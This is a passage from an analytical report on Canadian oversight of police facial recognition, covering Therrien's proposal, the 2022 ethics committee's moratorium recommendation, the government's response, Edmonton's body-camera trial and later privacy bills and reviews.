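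To issue a warrant under section 487.01 of the Criminal Code, a judge must have reasonable grounds to believe that someone has committed or will commit an offence, and that the search will yield information about it. At most public events police suspect no particular offence, so they could not get a warrant to scan the crowd. Program approval could therefore allow searches without the individual suspicion that a judge would require. But a regulator can assess how many faces a system scans in a year and whether it makes more mistakes with some groups than others, which is hard for a judge who sees one suspect at a time.

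Mustafa Farooq of the National Council of Canadian Muslims wanted police to go before a judge with evidence, as they do for a search warrant. Therrien did not rule out warrants in some cases, but said they were "not our starting point". Legislators could require a regulator to approve the program and a judge to approve the most intrusive searches within it.

Therrien's example also shows a conflict within the proposal. Cameras around a minister would capture everyone nearby, often including protesters, so the commissioners' own prohibitions might bar the program before the regulator could consider it. Therrien was explaining the procedure, not endorsing that use.

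Ya'ara Saks, a Liberal, called the details of the procedure "pretty thin". She asked who would decide that the risk justified using FRT, and worried that in urgent cases police would assess the risk only after using it. Therrien answered that the law cannot foresee every case, so police would have to assess the risk themselves. He said the regulator would discuss the method with police before the program began, approve the program, and handle complaints once it was running.

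He said who would judge the risk, but not what standard they would apply. His answer also meets only half of her concern, because the regulator would review the program in advance, but in an emergency an officer would still decide whether to run a particular search, and any outside review would come later. The commissioners also did not settle which body would review programs. When Villemure asked, Therrien said privacy regulators did not want a monopoly and that human rights commissions could handle discrimination. Sharing the task would bring in more expertise, but a police force would need to know which body's approval it needs.

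### The committee's version

Two of the four elements reappear almost word for word in the ethics committee's October report. In Recommendation 18, members asked for a moratorium and for oversight that includes "program level authorization or advance notification before use", along with the power to audit and issue binding orders. In Recommendation 19, they asked for "measures addressing accuracy, retention and transparency", again in Therrien's words, and added a strategy on informed consent. The addition does not suit policing well. Diane Poitras had warned the committee that consent is not always appropriate where one side has much more power, as the state does over a citizen.

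In Recommendation 11, the committee wanted legislation to define acceptable uses of FRT "or other algorithmic technologies" and to prohibit all others, including mass surveillance. This is far broader than the commissioners' proposal because it is not limited to police. Read literally, it would require Parliament to list every acceptable use of an algorithm. It is also less specific about policing, since it mentions neither serious crime nor peaceful protest.

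In Recommendation 12, the committee called for amending the Privacy Act to require government agencies to seek the Privacy Commissioner's advice and file impact assessments before they adopt facial recognition technology. An agency could comply without following the advice. Recommendation 10 is weaker still because it calls for policy measures, not legislation, and lists public notice, public comment, consultation with marginalized groups and independent oversight only as things those measures "could include".

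None of the 19 recommendations includes the necessity and proportionality test. This omission matters because the test is the only element that applies to individual deployments. If Parliament followed Recommendation 11 and listed robbery as an acceptable purpose, police could search a database of a million faces for a robber whom the victim already knew by name. The commissioners' scheme would prohibit that search because it is unnecessary. Several people had told members about the test. Therrien described it as the one principle that should bind every user of FRT, public or private, and Tim McSorley wanted private-sector privacy law to be based on it.

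### The 2025 biometrics guidance

Three years later, the Privacy Act still had no such test for federal institutions. On 11 August 2025, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada published new advice on biometrics for government and business, which it announced in *Privacy Commissioner of Canada publishes guidance on biometrics* (2025). Its *Guidance for processing biometrics* (2025) for federal institutions sets out four questions: whether a program is necessary for a specific aim, whether it will work, whether a less intrusive method would do, and whether the benefit justifies the loss of privacy. These closely match the questions in the 2022 police guidance.

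The OPC only "encourages" institutions to apply this test, but a Treasury Board directive (an administrative rule, not a statute) requires them to collect no more personal information than is demonstrably necessary. The OPC also advised institutions to prefer one-to-one checks to one-to-many searches and to avoid large central databases where they can. It said programs that lead to discriminatory profiling are likely to be inappropriate. For police use of FRT, it referred readers to the 2022 guidance, which the commissioners had intended as a stopgap.

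### Edmonton's body cameras

A trial in Alberta tested the oversight proposal in practice. On 3 December 2025, up to 50 officers in Edmonton began wearing cameras with facial recognition made by Axon, an American police equipment company. According to the Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025), no other police service in the world had tested them. The Western Standard reported that the software compared faces with the force's own mugshots to find people with outstanding warrants for serious crimes such as murder and robbery, as well as people with safety flags or cautions from earlier encounters. Officers received no alerts during their shifts, and trained staff reviewed the matches later.

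Parts of the trial fit the commissioners' proposal. The force announced the trial publicly, used its own images instead of a scraped database, and had people check the results. The Sentinel Colorado reported that the cameras were supposed to scan faces only when officers had begun an investigation or were answering a call, not while officers walked through a crowd.

Other parts of the trial fit badly. A caution from an earlier encounter is not a conviction for a serious crime, and a camera that scans whoever is in front of it will capture bystanders. Necessity is also hard to show, because officers received no alerts and the immediate purpose was to find out whether the technology worked. The police could reply that a silent trial is the safest way to gather the evidence of effectiveness that the commissioners want forces to have. Temitope Oriola, a criminologist at the University of Alberta,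 said that the tool might prove to be an improvement, "but we do not know that for sure", according to an Associated Press story in the Daily Herald.

The main dispute was whether the police needed approval from Diane McLeod, Alberta's privacy commissioner. She maintained that they did, and they disagreed, according to Biometric Update's *Edmonton police failed to get approval for FRT trial*. The force held that it had to carry out and submit an impact assessment, but not wait for permission. McLeod received the assessment on 2 December, the day of the announcement and one day before the trial began. She was particularly concerned about accuracy, The Record reported. The Edmonton Police Commission, the force's civilian oversight board, had reviewed the project in September and raised no objection, according to a statement by its chair that Biometric Update relayed from another outlet.

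The joint proposal would not clearly have prevented this. It lets legislators choose between requiring approval and requiring advance notice, and a police force that files an assessment the day before testing the technology can argue that it has given notice. The committee copied this choice into Recommendation 18. Advance notice protects the public only if the regulator has time to review the plan and the power to stop it. Quebec's regulator had that power over biometric databases in 2022, and the commissioners cited it as a model. Neither they nor the committee proposed a minimum waiting period.

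## Whether to suspend facial recognition, and how the government answered

Many witnesses asked the committee to stop police from using FRT until the statute the commissioners wanted became law. Therrien disagreed. The committee recommended a moratorium anyway, but with exceptions that bring it closer to his position.

### Four kinds of limit

Witnesses proposed limits that varied widely in strength. Esha Bhandari of the American Civil Liberties Union wanted a permanent ban on all government and police use, and Tamir Israel, a technology lawyer, wanted one on live recognition by police in public places. A full moratorium would stop police from using FRT until a new law is in force. A statute could instead prohibit some uses and allow others, which Therrien called a partial ban or partial moratorium. Police could also limit their own use voluntarily.

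Therrien told Joanne Thompson, a Liberal who had understood him to support a full moratorium, that he would not favour a complete ban in the period before a new law was adopted, according to the ethics committee's transcript. He said police had compelling reasons to use the technology in some cases, and he wanted a statute that prohibited the other uses. He also told members that privacy regulators could not impose a moratorium with the force of law, and that only legislation could bind the police.

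In the meantime, Therrien suggested that members could ask the RCMP to commit to the principles its representative had described to them. These included targeted, time-limited use, checks by trained experts, and treating a match as an investigative aid rather than confirmation of identity. He called such a commitment "a voluntary partial moratorium".

The RCMP could have made that commitment without waiting for Parliament. But the force would have judged its own compliance, and less than three months later it disclosed two facial recognition tools that its witnesses had not mentioned. Its principles also leave a lot of room for interpretation. A Clearview search for one suspect is targeted in the sense that police are looking for one person, but the software compares that person's face with billions of images of other people. None of the committee's 19 recommendations includes Therrien's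 suggestion.

### The arguments over a full moratorium

Cynthia Khoo, a fellow at the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto research group that studies technology and human rights, wanted a national pause on police use of FRT until it was shown to be reliable, necessary and proportionate to legitimate aims. The pause would cover all "algorithmic policing", meaning any technology that uses an automated formula to support police decisions. Meanwhile, a national commission or judicial inquiry would determine which uses the constitution and human rights law allow. She did not rule out local bans afterwards. Bhandari told members at least 23 American cities had halted police or government use.

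Brenda McPhail of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA) said a pause would give the government time to fix a major gap in federal privacy law, the Commissioner's lack of enforcement powers. She thought a pause mattered most in policing, where an error can change someone's life, but she also saw benefits in covering companies, since they sell the technology to public bodies.

Khoo and Therrien both relied on necessity and proportionality, but they disagreed about what police should do before it was clear how those tests apply. Khoo would have made police stop using facial recognition until they met the tests, while Therrien would have let them continue under the commissioners' guidance. Khoo's approach has a political advantage, because a suspension gives police a reason to press for a law that restores the tool, whereas they may be content to wait if they can keep using it.

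Owen Larter of Microsoft argued that legislators should regulate police use rather than suspend it. He said the company supported rules to protect human rights, prohibit mass surveillance and require transparency, and that these would build public trust. Microsoft sells facial recognition and so had a commercial interest in the outcome, though it had stopped selling the technology to American police. Larter said it had not done the same in Canada because Canada, unlike the United States, has a federal privacy framework. That is a weak reason, because the RCMP had used Clearview under that framework and the OPC could not order either of them to do anything.

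Colin Stairs of the Toronto police also opposed a moratorium. He saw a balance between public safety and human rights, and thought the important question was when to deploy the technology. A pause without exceptions would do the most harm in child exploitation cases like those the RCMP had described.

The drawbacks of imposing a moratorium or going without one depend on how long Parliament takes to pass a law. Therrien hoped it would act in the "not too distant future". By late August 2026, more than four years later, it had not passed the law he wanted. A full moratorium starting in 2022 might have kept police from using FRT to look for missing children throughout that time, unless it had pushed Parliament to move faster. Without a moratorium, police remained free to use FRT under laws that the commissioners considered inadequate.

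### What Recommendation 18 would suspend

The committee's chair, Pat Kelly, tabled the report on 4 October 2022. According to Kelly in *Sixth Report of the Standing Committee on Access to Information*, all four parties on the committee had agreed to every recommendation. The moratorium clause in Recommendation 18 applies to "(Federal) policing services and Canadian industries". It exempts any use of the technology that a judge has authorized, or on which the police force or company has held a "confirmed consultation" with the OPC.

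This is much weaker than the pause Khoo wanted, because a police force would need either a judge's authorization or a consultation with the OPC, not both. Consultation also doesn't require the OPC's approval, so the RCMP could go ahead with a program even after the OPC called it disproportionate. The committee did not define "confirmed", which might mean only that the OPC acknowledges the conversation took place. On the day of publication, CTV News' *MPs call for tight federal restriction on use of facial recognition technology* fairly described the exemption as court authorization or "input from the privacy watchdog".

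On police use, the clause is closer to Therrien's view than to Khoo's, because it would let police continue with compelling uses. They would in effect start consulting the regulator before the new law exists. But Therrien wanted legislators to list the permitted purposes, while the clause would allow a search for a shoplifter after the same consultation as a search for a murderer. He also did not regard warrants as the starting point, whereas under the clause a warrant would be a complete alternative to involving his office. The clause calls for the government to "impose" the moratorium but doesn't mention legislation. If he was right that only legislation can bind police, Parliament would have to pass one law to suspend FRT and another to regulate it, and the first might take nearly as long as the second.

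The committee went furthest beyond Therrien's proposal by including industry. He thought general principles were a sensible starting point for companies, with specific rules for especially dangerous uses. "Canadian industries" would cover a bank that lets customers log in with their faces as well as a company like Clearview. Each would have to consult the OPC or get a judge's authorization. Banks, unlike police, are not used to seeking judicial authorization, so most companies would probably choose consultation.

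That would give the OPC a lot of work but little control. The OPC could not veto a use, but a company or police force could point to the consultation as a sign that the use was acceptable. The clause leaves out the provincial regulators that also oversee businesses and does not specify when the moratorium would end. The committee asked for a regulatory framework in the same recommendation, but did not make one a condition for lifting the moratorium.

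### How many witnesses wanted a moratorium

In the summary of its report, the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics wrote that "a majority of witnesses" had recommended a moratorium. The footnote to a similar statement later in the report does not support this, because it lists only 11 witnesses and five written briefs. Eleven is a third of the 33 witnesses the committee counted, or 35% if Boileau and Stairs, whom it counted twice, are each counted once.

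With the eight briefs included, 16 of 41 witnesses and briefs supported a moratorium, or 39%, which is still less than a majority. That total counts the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group twice, because Tim McSorley testified for it and it also sent a brief. Bhandari, who is not in the footnote, would add one more if support for a ban counts as support for a moratorium.

Five of the eight briefs favoured a moratorium, and most of the witnesses who took a position on it probably did too. The committee named only Larter, Stairs and Therrien as opponents, and Therrien said the RCMP was also opposed. It would have been defensible to say that most witnesses who addressed the question supported a moratorium.

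### The Citizen Lab's assessment

On 11 November 2022, Citizen Lab, the research group Khoo represented, published *A Good Start*, which welcomed the moratorium but called it "unfortunately narrow" because it covered only facial recognition and only federal police. Provincial, regional and municipal forces were also using such tools or interested in them. The RCMP could easily get around the suspension by working with a local force that was still free to use FRT.

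The group thought that including industry might matter even more than limiting police. Together with Recommendation 1, on suppliers, this addressed companies collecting data and passing it to police who might otherwise need a warrant. But the group noted that the committee's other procurement proposals dealt more with disclosure than with preventing harm. It also objected that the committee had made three transparency measures subject to national security: publishing purchases and free trials, creating a public register of AI tools, and disclosing bias in government systems. Federal courts had repeatedly criticized security agencies for failing in their duty to be candid, so the group did not trust those agencies to apply the exception narrowly.

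Citizen Lab was partly assessing its own influence, because the committee had drawn on Khoo's testimony. Its argument about local police was persuasive, but it did not address the weakness of the consultation exemption. Citizen Lab had previously called for a moratorium until police tools met tests of necessity, proportionality and reliability, and Recommendation 18 includes none of these tests.

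### The government's response

François-Philippe Champagne, then Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, signed the Government of Canada's response to all 19 recommendations. He relied mainly on Bill C-27, which would have replaced PIPEDA's privacy rules and regulated some AI systems, and on a Department of Justice review of the Privacy Act, both already under way. The table gives his answers to the seven recommendations closest to Therrien's requests.

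| Recommendation | Government's answer |
|---|---|
| 1: Require institutions to ensure that suppliers act lawfully | Existing policies already set requirements for contracts; the Justice review would consider the committee's views. No commitment to amend section 4. |
| 11: Define acceptable uses and prohibit others | C-27 would allow regulations on "high-impact" AI systems; privacy law should remain neutral about technology. |
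| 12: Consult the Commissioner and file impact assessments before using FRT | Policy already requires assessments and notice to the Commissioner; the review was considering a legal duty to assess. |
| 16: Strengthen penalties | For companies, C-27 would provide orders and penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of global turnover, whichever was higher. For government institutions, the answer discussed only impact assessments. |
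| 17: Prohibit collecting images for FRT databases | No ban on specific technologies; C-27 would keep the narrow meaning of "publicly available", and the review was considering rules on such information. |
| 18: Impose a moratorium and create a framework | "Acknowledged", but no moratorium. The review was considering audit powers and binding compliance agreements. |
| 19: Protect accuracy, retention, transparency and consent | C-27 would strengthen the rules for companies; existing rules covered government, and the review was considering changes. |

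The government's response was most specific about companies and offered much less on police, although the RCMP case had helped prompt the study. The AI part of C-27 concerned systems in trade and commerce, so it did little to address the recommendation that Parliament define when police may search for a face. Compliance agreements would be weaker than the orders Therrien wanted, because the institution has to agree to them. The commissioners wanted limits on how long police may keep images, but the government cited a rule that sets only a minimum, requiring institutions to keep personal information for at least two years after using it for an administrative purpose.

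Many RCMP members had obtained Clearview's tool through free trials, and Recommendation 5 was that institutions disclose such trials. The government replied that it already published contracts worth more than $10,000, had no plans to publish smaller ones, and did not consider a one-time free trial an acquisition. Under that approach, the public might not learn of another force-wide experiment with free accounts.

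Several of the committee's witnesses, including McPhail and McSorley, signed a protest that the CCLA sent on 21 June 2023. The *Joint Letter of Concern regarding the government’s response to the ETHI Report*, from the Women's Legal Education and Action Fund (LEAF) and 11 other organizations, complained that the government had not engaged with the call for a moratorium. The complaint is fair about the police. The government defended technology-neutral law for industry by saying that it does not constrain innovation, but it never explained why the RCMP should not pause its use of facial recognition.

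The government had replied to Recommendation 4 that most police forces come under provincial law. The signatories also answered this point, noting that the RCMP has more than 700 detachments and polices more than 600 Indigenous communities. They objected to the government's reliance on a Treasury Board directive about automated decisions because the directive exempts national security systems and those developed or bought before April 2020. One of their foreign examples, a 2021 European Union ban on police FRT in public spaces, was wrong. The European Parliament had only called for a ban in a non-binding resolution.

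### Bill C-27 and its successor

The government introduced C-27 in June 2022, four months before the committee reported, so the bill could not have been a response to the recommendations. After the report, CCLA's *ETHI report on facial recognition technology released* urged members to amend the bill to reflect the committee's recommendations. Two years later, a member of Parliament told the House that the government had not implemented "a single one of the recommendations" (openparliament.ca, 2024). That was true at least of the changes that depended on C-27, which had not passed.

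The bill never became law because it was still in committee when the government ended the parliamentary session in January 2025, according to The Legal 500's *Canada tables Bill C-36*. The government's proposals to give the OPC order-making power and to regulate high-impact AI lapsed with it.

On 15 June 2026 Evan Solomon, the Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, introduced Bill C-36, a new attempt to replace the private-sector rules. The bill would create a regulator called the Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission and drop C-27's separate tribunal, according to Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long-awaited federal privacy reform legislation*. The new body could issue binding orders and penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater. Fines for the most serious offences could reach $25 million or 5%, according to the Government of Canada's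 (2026) summary of the bill.

The Privacy Commissioner had sought these powers for years and had asked for them again only a week earlier, CFJC Today reported. But he would not receive them. His authority over the private sector would pass to the new commission, according to BetaKit's *With update to Canada’s privacy laws, feds are building a “super-regulator”*.

In a future case like Clearview's, the commission would investigate the company and the OPC would investigate the police. The OPC might have to wait for the commission to decide whether the company had broken the law before making another finding like the one against the RCMP. The part of Recommendation 18 that requires companies to consult the OPC would also make little sense, because the OPC would no longer regulate them.

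According to the Parliament of Canada's *C-36* (2026), the bill had its first reading on the day Solomon introduced it. Parliament still listed it at second reading on 25 August 2026.

### The 2026 review of the Privacy Act

C-36 would not govern the RCMP's own collection of personal information, which falls under the Privacy Act. On 2 April 2026 Shafqat Ali, the minister who heads the Treasury Board, opened another review of that law, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Government of Canada launches review of the Privacy Act* (2026). One of the review's main aims is to let federal programs share data so that people do not have to provide the same information repeatedly.

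The government's discussion paper, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *2026 Review of the Privacy Act* (2026), lists the committee's facial recognition report among the work it builds on. It proposes replacing section 4's loose standard with a legal test. An institution would need authority for its program, and the data would have to be necessary and likely to achieve a defined purpose, with no less intrusive way of reasonably achieving it. This would put part of Therrien's necessity and proportionality test into law. But a search could meet all four criteria and still intrude on privacy more than its purpose justifies, so the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) also asked for an explicit proportionality requirement in its August submission.

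The test would not settle the dispute over suppliers, because its first criterion concerns the institution's authority, not how a supplier obtained the data. In the OPC's submission, Dufresne did not ask for a requirement to check suppliers, and none of his recommendations deals specifically with facial recognition.

Under the paper's proposals, the law would also require a privacy impact assessment when a program uses personal data to make a decision about someone. Police could argue that a facial recognition match is only a lead, not a decision. That argument would be weaker under Dufresne's proposal, which would legally require assessments for high-risk activities, including those that involve sensitive information or high-impact AI.

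The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat partly departs from Recommendation 17 on collecting images from the web. It would class biometric data used to identify people as sensitive and give it the strongest safeguards, but would give fewer safeguards to "publicly available" data, including what people publish about themselves in a public forum. A photograph on an open social media page might therefore receive weak protection until software converts the face into numbers. The paper excludes data that a person would reasonably expect to remain private from the "publicly available" category, but the draft legal definition does not include that limit, and Dufresne wants it added. The paper also mentions that institutions scrape data for valid purposes, and would require them to dispose of any unnecessary data they collect in the process.

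The government's proposal on enforcement falls well short of what Therrien requested in 2022. Under the proposal, the Commissioner could order an institution to write and publish a corrective action plan, and could go to court if the institution did not carry it out. But the institution would choose the measures and the deadlines. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada warned that this could replace "one non-binding mechanism with another", and asked for power to order compliance with the Act as a last resort. If this scheme had applied in 2021, the RCMP could have responded to the Clearview finding with a plan that improved training but did not commit it to stop using unlawfully collected data.

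Another proposal might help more with the disagreement over section 4. The government is considering letting people take any Privacy Act complaint to the Federal Court, which could award damages in some cases. Someone whose image police had obtained from an unlawful database could then ask a judge whether the police had broken the law, even if no prosecution followed. According to the Government of Canada's *Privacy Act modernization*, the government plans to publish a report on the review's findings. Any change to the Act would then need a bill.
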